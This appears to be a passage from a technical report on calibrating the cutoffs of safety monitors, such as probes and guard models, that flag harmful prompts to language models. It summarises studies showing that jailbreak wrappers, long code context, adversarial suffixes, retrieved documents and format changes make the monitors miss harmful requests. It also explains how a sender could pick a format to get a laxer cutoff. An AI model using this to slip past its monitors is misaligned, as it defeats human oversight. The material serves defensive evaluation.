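One false flag corresponds to 0.88%, so each column contains about 113 prompts. Granite Guardian's increase from two flags to twelve is unlikely to be chance. Qwen3Guard's increase from none to four could more easily be chance, because four flags distributed at random across the two sets would all land among the prompts with three trigger words about one time in sixteen. A rate of zero doesn't necessarily indicate a good detector, because a guard model that rarely flags anything will also do well on a test with no harmful prompts.

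NotInject's prompts with one trigger word and those with three are different texts in a similar plain layout. The results therefore show that suspicious vocabulary can raise the FPR at a fixed cutoff, which is relevant to templates whose headings contain such words. The results can't be used to estimate the effect of headings, brackets or indentation themselves.

### Whole code repositories around a request

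The largest measured effects of added text come from the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues took harmless coding questions from their short test set and had Gemini name several related public code repositories for each. They kept the repositories with permissive licences and placed the code before or after the question. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built long attack prompts in a similar way, using harmful requests from a separate set and placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

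Each adjustable cutoff was calibrated on short prompts and then left unchanged. The table also includes the harmful requests from the short-attack column placed inside jailbreak wrappers, which are texts meant to trick a model into answering.

| Detector | Benign, short: flagged | Benign, long code: flagged | Attacks, short: missed | Attacks, long code: missed | Attacks, jailbreak wrapper: missed |
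|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Maximum-pooling probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
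| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% |

The long benign prompts contain questions from the short benign set, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the surrounding text on false positives. An operator who had approved the maximum-pooling probe based on short prompts would have had no warning of its false flags on long ones. The false positive rate rose much less for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which takes the highest attention-weighted average over ten-token windows. Its rate went from 0.7% to 1.23%. That is still about 5,300 extra false flags per million long benign requests, although the published rates have no error bars and some of the difference may be chance.

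Pooling doesn't fully determine the error rate on long prompts. A second maximum-pooling probe's error rate rose from 0.3% to only 7.76% on them. Each entry also comes from a single training run, so another run could have produced a different result.

The evidence on missed attacks is less direct because the short and long attack sets contain different requests. But the long attacks can't simply be harder to detect, because the selected probe missed only 3% of them, compared with 8.6% of the short ones, while still flagging few of the harmless long prompts. The mean-pooled linear probe's 99% miss rate on long attacks is therefore probably due mostly to the added code. An operator who checked only false positives would miss this problem, because the probe's FPR on long prompts is low. The maximum-pooling probe has the opposite problem. It catches every long attack but also flags 82% of the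 harmless long prompts.

Language models that read the text themselves can also miss long attacks more often than short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, and the larger Flash model did slightly better on the long set.

The jailbreak column gives a cleaner comparison of recall, because the requests and cutoffs are the same with and without the wrapper. The wrappers raised the mean-pooled probe's miss rate from 14% to 70% and lowered the selected probe's from 8.6% to 2.4%. The same added text can therefore lower one detector's scores and raise another's, perhaps because the selected probe also scores jailbreak wording as harmful. No harmless requests appeared in these wrappers, so their effect on FPR is unknown.

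These tests show that surrounding text alone can make an operating point unusable. But the wrappers were extreme, consisting of either nearly a million tokens of code or text designed to deceive a model. A 50-token support-ticket template could have a much smaller effect. The published rates also don't separate prompts by where the request appeared relative to the code.

### Retrieved documents in a guard model's input

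Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question before sending it to a language model. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested how these documents affect guard models. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and gave each to five models, first alone and then in a standard template with five related passages from Wikipedia. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards.

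The main measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes when the documents are added. It averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%. About 72% of the flips turned a correct label into a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, at 24%, and about 90% of its flips were from caught to missed. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, it would newly miss about 216 and newly catch about 24.

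The flip rate alone doesn't determine the change in error rates, because flips from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct cancel out. With one document, about half of Llama Guard 3's flips were from correct to wrong, so its miss rate would have hardly changed even though the labels of individual queries did. With ten documents, 75% of its flips were from correct to wrong. For Llama Guard 4, that share rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten.

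One document was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more increased the total only modestly. She et al. conclude that length is probably not the main cause. However, going from no documents to one also adds the retrieval template, so the template's wording and layout may explain part of the effect. The documents' relevance had no consistent effect on these input labels. Random Wikipedia passages caused fewer flips than related ones in Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4 and slightly more in Llama Guard 2.

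She and colleagues also had the guard models judge 54,179 responses, each shown once with the query alone and once with the query and its documents. The flip rate averaged 8.4%. They labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% went from correct to wrong. The models' stability ranking for responses was completely different from their ranking for queries. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the Llama Guard models on queries and the most stable on responses, so an operator who uses one guard model for both tasks has to test it on both.

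The study is direct evidence that benign wrapper text can change a guard model's decisions. The main test contains only harmful queries, so it can't be used to measure an FPR, but She and colleagues report that labels of harmless queries also flip. They recorded labels, not scores, so the results don't show whether the harmful queries scored just below the cutoff or far below it. Lowering the cutoff would be practical only if they scored just below it.

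### The same wrapper on harmful and harmless requests

Luo and colleagues ran the most informative wrapper experiment, because they wrapped both harmful and harmless requests. They took 100 of each from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and scored every request with and without a jailbreak wrapper. They used five kinds of wrapper, balanced across the harmful and harmless requests.

The detector uses a short learned sequence inserted near the system prompt. It measures how strongly the model's final token attends to that sequence and converts the measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The sequence is always in the same place, so a wrapper in the user's message doesn't change where the detector measures attention.

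They report the average effect of harmfulness on the score (0.521), the average effect of the wrapper (−0.094), and the interaction between the two (−0.257). The change within each class follows from the last two numbers:

change for harmful requests = −0.094 − 0.257/2 = −0.22,
change for harmless requests = −0.094 + 0.257/2 = +0.03.

The wrapper lowered harmful inputs' scores considerably and raised harmless inputs' scores slightly. The gap between the two classes' average scores shrank from 0.65 to 0.39, and AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.803, so no new cutoff could restore both original error rates. Four other ways of reading the model gave AUCs between 0.75 and 0.83 on wrapped inputs, so the inserted sequence isn't the reason for the weak separation.

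Luo and colleagues then used benign prompts to set a cutoff with a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The actual FPR was 5.7%, reasonably close to the target. They also checked which wrapped harmful requests got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The filter caught 31 of the 73 requests that didn't get one but only 4 of the 27 that did, for a total recall of 35%. With a target of 10%, the actual FPR was 11.1% and recall rose to 67%, but the filter still missed 19 of the 27 successful attacks.

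A recall figure for harmful requests can thus overstate how much harm a filter prevents, if the model would have refused most of the requests the filter catches. The pattern also appeared among the plain harmful requests, so the wrapper didn't cause it. The 27 successes are a small sample, and an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, identified them. A second judge identified only 14 of the 27.

These wrappers were jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary template. The same design would measure that effect equally well, since it needs only matched harmful and benign requests, with and without the template.

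### A cutoff moved to a new source

Some of the largest failures occur when the test prompts come from a different source than the training prompts, even if every prompt is plain text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four open models using the 450 prompts in XSTest. Of these, 250 are harmless questions with alarming words, and 200 are unsafe counterparts that use the same words. Tsatsos tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models may refuse too readily, and on ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

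| Result on the new prompts | Range across four models |
|---|---|
| AUC, toxic against harmless OR-Bench prompts | 0.669–0.840 |
| Toxic OR-Bench prompts flagged at the default cutoff | 59–81% |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged at the default cutoff | 29–42% |
| Alpaca instructions flagged at the default cutoff | 0–3% |
| Toxic OR-Bench prompts flagged at a cutoff that catches 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts | 19–34% |

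The default cutoff flags about a third of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, but an operator who measured false positives only on Alpaca would conclude that it is safe. The false positive rate on the dangerous-sounding prompts rose to between 38% and 68% when Tsatsos applied the probes, unchanged, to versions of the models further trained on another model's reasoning.

Some of the drop in recall from 90% to between 19% and 34% is probably optimism bias, which would have appeared on new XSTest prompts as well. Tsatsos probably set the 90% cutoff on the same 450 prompts that had trained the probes. A probe with thousands of weights can push its training examples far from the boundary, and new prompts wouldn't score as high. The position of the cutoff supports this explanation. On unseen XSTest prompts, the probes had AUCs around 0.9. In the two-normal model, a cutoff midway between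 the classes would then catch 82% of unsafe prompts, so catching 90% would require a cutoff below the midpoint. Yet the 90% cutoff caught far fewer toxic prompts than the default did, so it was higher than the default.

No prompt in this study had a chat template or any other wrapper, so wrappers can't explain the failures, and we can't predict their effect from this study. It does show how easily an operator could blame a wrapper for a shift caused by the requests, since a new application often brings both a new wrapper and different requests.

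### A fifth-percentile cutoff on requests about the same topic

For each of five models, the main experiment in *The Entanglement Wall* set the probe's cutoff at the fifth percentile of 100 harmful scores, so that it would catch about 95% of similar requests. This reverses the benign-quantile rule by aiming for a given recall and leaving the FPR uncontrolled.

The harmful calibration prompts came from AdvBench. The study kept the probes and cutoffs fixed and applied them to new AdvBench prompts, the harmless part of XSTest, and several sets of matched pairs. In each pair, one request asks for harmful help, such as deploying malware, and the other asks for help with legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysing malware after an attack.

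| Test requests | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| New AdvBench prompts and harmless XSTest prompts | 94–98% | 0–1.2% |
| Main set of 70 matched pairs | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three further sets, 380 matched pairs in total | 84–100% | 47–100% |

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged none of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts but 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the main set. Recall stayed near its target throughout, so an operator who tracked only recall would have missed these false positives.

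Choosing a new cutoff helped only partly. After the cutoffs were refitted on some of the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate on the other pairs was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same activations made the opposite mistake, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests while flagging at most 21% of the harmless ones.

The study removed final punctuation, used no chat template and gave the two requests in each pair a similar form, so formatting stays roughly constant while the topic changes. Language models wrote the pairs and one researcher reviewed them, so the false positive rates don't estimate the rates in real traffic. They do show the risk of using calibration sets whose harmless prompts are all far from the subject of the harmful ones.

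### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), by Max Fomin, tests whether probes have merely learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. It uses 18 datasets containing about 105,000 examples of jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless inputs. Fomin trains a probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

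Fomin merged two of the datasets before the test because both use the same system prompts to protect a password. If only one had been left out, the probe would still have been trained on the same wrapper text. Of the 17 datasets after the merge, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. For these eleven, the test can measure only recall or FPR at a chosen cutoff, not AUC.

According to Luo and colleagues, Fomin's work found that ordinary splits, which put examples from the same source in both the training and test data, overstate AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A comparison from the same project also gives error rates at two cutoffs for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B:

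| Inputs | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs flagged | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Direct harmful requests caught | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Hidden instructions in emails, code and tables caught | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Hidden instructions in the results of an agent's tools caught | 99.2% | 91.5% |

The same stricter cutoff lowers recall by 5 points on direct requests and by nearly 14 on instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. A single recall figure for all malicious inputs would hide this difference. Emails, code and tool results have different layouts, but they also contain different attacks from different authors, so the comparison can't show how much of the variation is due to format.

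### A self-harm detector on production logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector that did well on its own test data but poorly in use. They trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers, then applied it to 20,000 labelled prompts and responses from a language-model service.

| Measure | Forum test set | Forum posts after paraphrasing | Service logs |
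|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.13% | 97.31% | 30.19% |
| Recall | 96.03% | 69.85% | 35.96% |
| FPR | 1.77% | 1.87% | 0.37% |

The detector's FPR on the logs was about a fifth of its FPR on the forum posts, although Zhang and Ren describe it as almost unusable because of false refusals. Precision fell because self-harm was rare in the logs. The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 cases, and that the detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false flags. If half of the logs had concerned self-harm, the same recall and FPR would have given a precision of 99%. Recall fell by 60 percentage points, which is more serious. With only 89 cases, the 95% interval for recall on the logs runs from about 26% to 47%.

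The paraphrased posts help separate the effect of wording from that of source. Zhang and Ren had a small language model rewrite the forum test set, then ran the same detector on the rewritten posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false positive rate barely changed. Rewording therefore lowered the scores of many harmful posts without raising those of many harmless ones. An operator who checked only harmless posts would have missed the drop in recall.

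The paraphrasing changed some content as well as form. One published paraphrase leaves out several sentences about loneliness that the detector may have needed. More than 98% of the pairs had a similarity score above 0.8, but that score can stay high when such details are lost. The move from forum posts to logs changed the topic, writers, length and layout together, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them.

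### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

A detector's error rates can change because it no longer ranks harmful inputs above benign ones, because its scores are no longer accurate probabilities, or because its old threshold is now in the wrong place. Luo and colleagues measured these failures separately. They trained their score on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and tested it on rewritten or translated held-out prompts and on WildJailbreak, an independent collection.

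AUC measures how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful prompts. Luo and colleagues report F1 at the original cutoff of 0.5 and again after adjusting the cutoff using some labelled examples of the new prompts.

| Test prompts | AUC | Calibration error | F1, cutoff 0.5 | F1, moved cutoff |
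|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 4.5 points | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 4.1 points | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3 points | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 24.7 points | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 23.2 points | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6 points | 0.559 | 0.664 |

The English round trip, a mild rewording by machine translation, did not hurt the classifier's performance. AUC was almost the same on paraphrases and WildJailbreak, but on WildJailbreak the predicted probabilities were much less accurate and the old cutoff performed much worse, so AUC alone would not have shown the difference.

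Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 fell further than AUC. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two measures have different scales and F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. On WildJailbreak, even the best cutoff had an F1 of only 0.678, so moving the cutoff could recover at most a third of the drop from 0.925. When Luo and colleagues weighted both classes equally, a cutoff chosen on the original data reached an F1 of 0.790, compared with 0.796 for the best cutoff. Much of the apparent threshold failure on this set therefore came from a different proportion of harmful prompts. For two other kinds of internal score, the gap between the original and best cutoffs remained larger.

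The choice of classifier also had a large effect on the ranking. Luo and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Logistic regression and another linear method ranked the original prompts about as well, with AUCs near 0.98, but their average AUCs across the shifted sets were 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost.

A new cutoff is enough if only the threshold is wrong, and recalibration can correct the probabilities if the ranking is intact. Neither helped with the encoded prompts, because the score no longer ranked them better than chance.

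Luo and colleagues also tested a benign-quantile cutoff. It met its target false positive rate on data similar to the calibration set. Its recall was close to that of the best possible cutoff on paraphrases and on the English prompts. But on WildJailbreak, where the benign prompts also came from a new source, it caught 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% for the best possible cutoff.

Under the two-normal model with an AUC of 0.85, a recall of 25% corresponds to an FPR of about 1.6%, and a recall of 3% to an FPR of about 0.04%. On these numbers, the old cutoff would be about 1.2 standard deviations too high, though real scores may have different tails. The detector would raise fewer false flags than planned, so monitoring for an unexpected increase in flags wouldn't reveal the problem.

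## Testing a cutoff against formatting and keeping it valid

An operator can measure how wrapper text affects a cutoff by scoring the same requests with and without each wrapper. Which remedies can work depends on how the wrapper changes the scores of harmful and benign requests. Templates, models and users change after launch, so the operator has to keep checking the cutoff.

### The crossed wrapper test

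The test has six steps:

1. Log the complete text that the classifier receives from each application, and group it by template, system prompt and type of attachment. Keep a typical example and a very long example of each.
2. Fix the cutoff, then take labelled benign and harmful requests that didn't help choose it.
3. Put every request, benign and harmful, into every wrapper, and keep a plain copy. With 200 benign requests, 60 harmful ones and four wrappers, this gives 1,300 inputs.
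4. Check that the wrapper hasn't changed the intent. A template that begins "Explain why nobody should answer this:" turns a harmful request into a harmless one.
5. Score all inputs with the production software, so that its chat template and length limit take effect.
6. For each wrapped input, record the change in score from the plain copy and whether the decision flipped. Then calculate the false positive rate (FPR) and recall separately for each wrapper.

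Reporting the average score change in each class, preferably in logits, is also useful because a new cutoff can correct for a shift that both classes share but not for one that brings their scores closer together.

A test with only benign requests can be misleading. Of the five guard models that She and colleagues tested by adding Wikipedia passages to queries, Llama Guard 4 changed the fewest labels on harmless queries but was the least stable on harmful ones. The passages mostly shifted labels towards "safe", which lowered the false positive rate but also made the models miss more harmful requests.

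The effect can also depend on the model. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested 850 harmful requests in a jailbreak template, with and without a suffix designed to defeat a model's safety training. They used a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, and set its cutoff for an FPR of 5%. The suffix lowered recall from 94% to 11% on Llama 2 and from 97% to 0.7% on Llama 3, but recall stayed above 99% on Mistral. An ordinary template should have a smaller effect than an attack, but a test on one model can't replace a test on another.

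### A worked example

Suppose the test gives these invented results for a cutoff with an intended FPR of 1%. The brackets contain exact 95% intervals.

| Version | Benign flagged, of 200 | FPR | Harmful caught, of 60 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 1% (0.1–3.6%) | 48 | 80% (68–89%) |
| JSON | 3 | 1.5% (0.3–4.3%) | 45 | 75% (62–85%) |
| Support ticket | 14 | 7% (3.9–11.5%) | 51 | 85% (73–93%) |
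| Long system prompt | 2 | 1% (0.1–3.6%) | 46 | 77% (64–87%) |
| Code file | 1 | 0.5% (0–2.8%) | 27 | 45% (32–58%) |

The FPR averages 2.5% across the four wrappers, and recall averages 70%. An operator with an FPR limit of 3% might therefore approve the cutoff, although it flags 7% of harmless support tickets and misses more than half of the harmful requests wrapped in code files. The code file also has the lowest FPR in the table, so a test on benign requests alone would make it look like the safest wrapper.

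The intervals for plain requests and support tickets barely separate, but they don't use the fact that the requests are the same. McNemar's test does. It looks only at the requests whose decision changed:

| | Flagged in the ticket | Passed in the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged plain | 1 | 1 |
| Passed plain | 13 | 185 |

Fourteen decisions flipped, 13 of them from pass to flag. If the template had no effect on decisions, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

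p = 2 × (1 + 14) / 2¹⁴ = 0.0018.

The FPR rises by 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.6. Multiplying the p-value by four to allow for the four wrappers gives 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Pairing helps most when the classifier flags many requests in both versions. If it had flagged 20 plain requests and 32 tickets, with 19 requests flagged in both versions, McNemar's test would give the same p-value of 0.0018. A test that treated the plain requests and tickets as unrelated groups would give about 0.07.

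Counting flips is still a weak way to detect small effects. A wrapper that doubled the FPR from 1% to 2% would add only two flags among 200 requests. The score changes are more informative because every request contributes. If the changes vary between requests with a standard deviation of half the benign spread, 200 requests measure the average change with a standard error of 0.035 of that spread. The operator could then easily detect an average rise of 0.25 of the spread, enough to more than double the FPR at a 0.1% cutoff. The highest-scoring benign requests need a separate check, since a wrapper can raise their scores without changing the average much.

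Recall is also worth reporting at slightly higher and lower cutoffs, because nearly identical inputs have nearly identical scores, and a small change in the cutoff can change how all of them are classified. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one set of 500 attack prompts that shared a template and an underlying request. On Llama 2, MTK's recall on these prompts rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

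### Resampling requests and holding out templates

The example has 1,000 benign rows but only 200 benign requests. For a bootstrap interval, the operator should draw 200 requests with replacement, keep all five versions of each, and recalculate the rates.

The effect of accounting for related results varies. When Luo and colleagues grouped the rewritten and translated versions of each prompt, their intervals narrowed slightly, to 0.94 times the ungrouped width. In another analysis, they estimated that results from 23 combinations of models and attacks, which shared a pool of 200 requests, gave only about as much information as 2.5 independent results.

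Resampling requests measures uncertainty about new requests in the same wrappers, but not the potentially larger uncertainty about new wrappers. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply if it resembles the records the agent has retrieved. Xiao set a cutoff for each of two language models on 192 legitimate replies to 24 request templates, and neither cutoff flagged any of those replies. On 24 new templates, the cutoffs flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

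The format of the records changed along with the templates, so the templates may not explain the whole increase. This guardrail also measures copied text, not harm. The result is still a good reason to set a cutoff without some of the templates and then test it on them.

Xiao also resampled whole templates. At its default cutoff, the guardrail flagged 36% of the first model's legitimate replies, with a 95% interval from 22% to 52%. Treating the 192 replies as independent would give an interval of roughly 30% to 43%. Part of the extra width comes from letting the mixture of tasks vary between resamples.

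The wrapper with the highest measured FPR tends to have a lower true FPR than the measurement suggests, because random error that raises a wrapper's measured FPR also makes it more likely to rank first. An operator should confirm the result on new requests before making a major fix for that wrapper.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the user's text | Shifts caused by the operator's own wrapper | Can miss harm that depends on context |
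| Train on wrapped examples | Classes that move closer together | Retraining, a new cutoff and new tests |
| Recentre scores per application | A shift shared by both classes | A modest benign sample per application |
| Separate cutoff per known source | A change in the upper tail of benign scores | A large benign sample per source |
| One cutoff for the worst wrapper | False flags in all tested wrappers | Lower recall in the other formats |
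| Escalate instead of refusing | Harm to users from false flags | More second checks, and no fewer misses |

Scoring only the user's text is simple with a guard model, which can receive the message without its template. With a probe, a system prompt above the user's tokens has already changed their activations, so pooling over those tokens alone doesn't remove its effect. Removing it takes another pass through the language model, which uses up much of the compute that a probe saves. Attachments still need a score because some harm depends on context. "Finish the missing function" is harmless alone, but not if the attached file is half-written ransomware.

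Training can improve how a classifier ranks inputs, which changing the cutoff cannot do. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to give paraphrases of the same text consistent scores, and reports that this also made their probabilities more accurate. Paraphrasing changes the words of a request rather than the text around it, so a similar benefit for templates is plausible but unproven. The training data need both benign and harmful requests in every template. If only the harmful examples were formatted as support tickets, the classifier could learn to treat all tickets as harmful.

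Adding examples in one format can also lower recall on others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful examples with prompts in the format of a single attack, then reset the cutoff for a 5% FPR. On Llama 3, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on eleven other kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall fell from 44% to 32% on that attack and from 47% to 10% on the others. Retraining a probe differs from changing stored examples, but it could cause similar trade-offs, so an operator who retrains one should test every format again.

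Recentring subtracts a typical benign score for each application:

recentred score = score − median benign score in that application.

Adjusting the cutoff using the median score takes far less data than setting a separate cutoff, because the median is easier to estimate than the top 0.1% of scores. With 50 benign requests and roughly normal scores, the median has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations. In the two-normal model, an error of that size would move the true false positive rate from 0.1% to either 0.05% or 0.18%, depending on its direction. That may be acceptable, whereas 50 requests are too few to certify a separate cutoff at a 0.1% false positive rate.

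Recentring doesn't correct differences in spread. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) shows this in a detector of watermarked text, which carries a hidden statistical signal. The detector's scores are already centred near zero for every kind of innocent text, but their standard deviation is about 0.9 for one source and 1.0 to 1.3 for the others. A cutoff that flagged about 1% of the first source flagged 1.8% to 4.7% of the others. Normal distributions with those standard deviations would give 1.8% to 5.4%, so the difference in spread is enough to explain the higher rates.

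Recalibrating probabilities with one fixed formula has a similar limit. Luo and colleagues fitted such a formula on their original data. It improved the probabilities on five shifted datasets but raised the calibration error on mildly reworded English prompts from 4 to 17 percentage points.

A separate cutoff for each source adapts to the whole upper tail of that source's benign scores, but each source then needs its own benign sample. Certifying with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate (FPR) is at most 1% takes at least 299 benign inputs per source, or 5,980 for 20 applications. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reset the cutoffs of several guard models for robot instructions using 71 benign examples. Each cutoff flagged one of them, or 1.4%, so it depended on the one or two highest scores. At the same 95% confidence, the upper limit on the FPR of such a cutoff is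 6.5%.

Recalibrating a cutoff for a new source can also show how weak the detector is there. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's cutoff for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, the same cutoff gave an FPR between 12% and 20% across four models. Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the FPR close to 5%, but average recall across twelve kinds of attack, which had been between 77% and 95% at the higher FPR, fell to between 40% and 71%.

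An operator who can't identify the source of each request may prefer a single cutoff for all requests. *WoE Wrote It?* calculates a cutoff for each of four sources and uses the highest, which kept every source near the 1% target but modestly reduced recall. The source with the highest cutoff varied between the six watermarked models, so testing only the source that looks most troublesome wouldn't have been enough.

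This approach misses more harmful requests when the sources differ a lot. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), cutoffs set to flag 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat, another public collection of conversations. Keeping the FPR at 1% on LMSYS-Chat required stricter cutoffs, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. On the 344 requests the study used to count misses, the stricter cutoff raised Latent Guard's misses from 261 to 283 and Llama Guard 3's from 321 to 330.

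In the two-normal model, suppose one wrapper raises all scores by one standard deviation. To keep the FPR on wrapped inputs at 0.1%, a single cutoff would have to rise from 3.09 to 4.09. Recall would then be 46% on wrapped inputs but would fall from 46% to 14% on all other inputs. Separate cutoffs would keep recall at 46% on both.

Escalation works well when a wrapper raises benign scores, as the support ticket does in the example. A million harmless tickets would produce 70,000 second checks instead of the planned 10,000, and few users would notice. Escalation doesn't help with the code file, because harmful requests in that format score too low to reach the second check.

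If a product has a few known templates and the test finds similar shifts in both classes, recentring is a sensible first step. Separate cutoffs are better once a source has several hundred benign requests, or several thousand for a 0.1% limit. If the two classes' scores have moved closer together, the operator has to change the classifier's input or its training.

### When the sender can choose the cutoff

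A serious objection to any cutoff that depends on format is that an attacker can change the format to get a higher cutoff, for example by adding a few lines of code. With cutoffs of 3.09 for plain text and 4.09 for code, adding a short snippet that barely changed the score would reduce recall from 46% to 14%.

The operator can avoid this by basing the cutoff only on facts that the sender doesn't control. These include the identity of the application that sent the request, if the operator's server verifies it, and the template that the server added. The sender controls the message's language, its length, any label inside it and whether it contains code, even though the operator can measure all of these accurately.

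An attacker can still use whichever public application has the most lenient cutoff, or register a new application as a coding tool. Operators should therefore assign cutoffs themselves, limit how far they can differ, and check recall at the most lenient one. With recentring, a customer who sends many high-scoring requests raises their own median and so loosens their cutoff. Operators can prevent this by calculating the median on a reviewed sample and then freezing it.

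### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a new cutoff runs on live traffic but doesn't affect anyone. The operator can proceed as follows:

1. Log each request's score, source and template version, together with the decisions of the old and new cutoffs. Act only on the old one.
2. Run the trial for at least a full week, and until the main sources have enough requests. At an FPR of 0.1%, 100,000 benign requests give about 100 flags, which measures the rate to within about 20%.
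3. Have reviewers read a sample of the requests on which the two decisions differ.
4. Switch to the new cutoff only if every main source meets limits set before the trial, and keep the old one ready in case of problems.

If only the cutoff changes, decisions can differ only for requests that score between the old and new values, so the reviewers' labels apply directly to the choice between the two cutoffs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their probe-based system this way for a month.

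In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version for software that checks the actions of AI assistants in hospitals. Each threshold has a version number and a permitted range. When staff override the software too often, the hospital adjusts the threshold in shadow mode and puts it back into use only after clinicians have reviewed it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the framework on past records but not in live care, so its benefits are untested.

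Users never see a shadow decision, so the trial can't measure how they would respond to a refusal. Innocent users might rephrase or give up, and attackers might keep trying until something passed.

### Flag rates and labelled samples after launch

After launch, the easiest check is to count flags per source. Suppose an application sends 10,000 requests a day and normally produces ten flags. If flags are independent, the chance of 20 or more in a day is about 0.35%, so an alarm set at 20 would sound by chance about once a year. With 50 such applications, false alarms would come about once a week. The operator also needs an alarm for unusually few flags, since a new template may have lowered all scores.

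A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the classifier still works. The rate is

flag rate = (1 − π) × FPR + π × recall,

where π is the base rate. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, a million requests at a cutoff of 3.09 produce about 1,000 false flags and 46 correct ones. If recall then falls from 46% to 14%, the total drops by about 32 flags, which is no more than its normal random variation from day to day. At higher base rates the drop is larger, but a small rise in false flags can cancel it.

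Detecting such a fall requires labels from both sides of the cutoff. Labels on flagged requests give only precision. Random requests below the cutoff are nearly all harmless, so it helps to sample more heavily just below it and weight the results by the size of each group. The following example is invented:

| Group | Requests | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the group |
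|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,450 | 200 | 60 | 435 |
| Just below the cutoff | 20,000 | 500 | 5 | 200 |
| Everything else | 978,550 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 435/635, or 69%. But finding no harmful requests among 1,000 only limits the harmful share of the last group to 0.3%, which could be more than 2,900 requests. Recall could then be as low as 12%. Labelling live traffic is therefore a poor way to rule out misses far below the cutoff, although it works well for finding misses near it. The operator can look for the distant misses by regularly sending the labelled harmful requests from the crossed test through the current templates and counting how many the classifier catches.

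The operator should also repeat the whole crossed test after any change to the language model, the chat template, a system prompt, the guard model's own prompt or the maximum input length. Even an unchanged cutoff needs this check, because a model update can raise its FPR, as happened with Shire and Kim's frozen probe, whose FPR rose from 1% to 15%. Running the same requests before and after the change gives paired results, so McNemar's test applies again. Storing each cutoff with the versions it was tested on lets the software detect an untested combination and escalate flagged requests until the test is done.

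### Automatic drift detection

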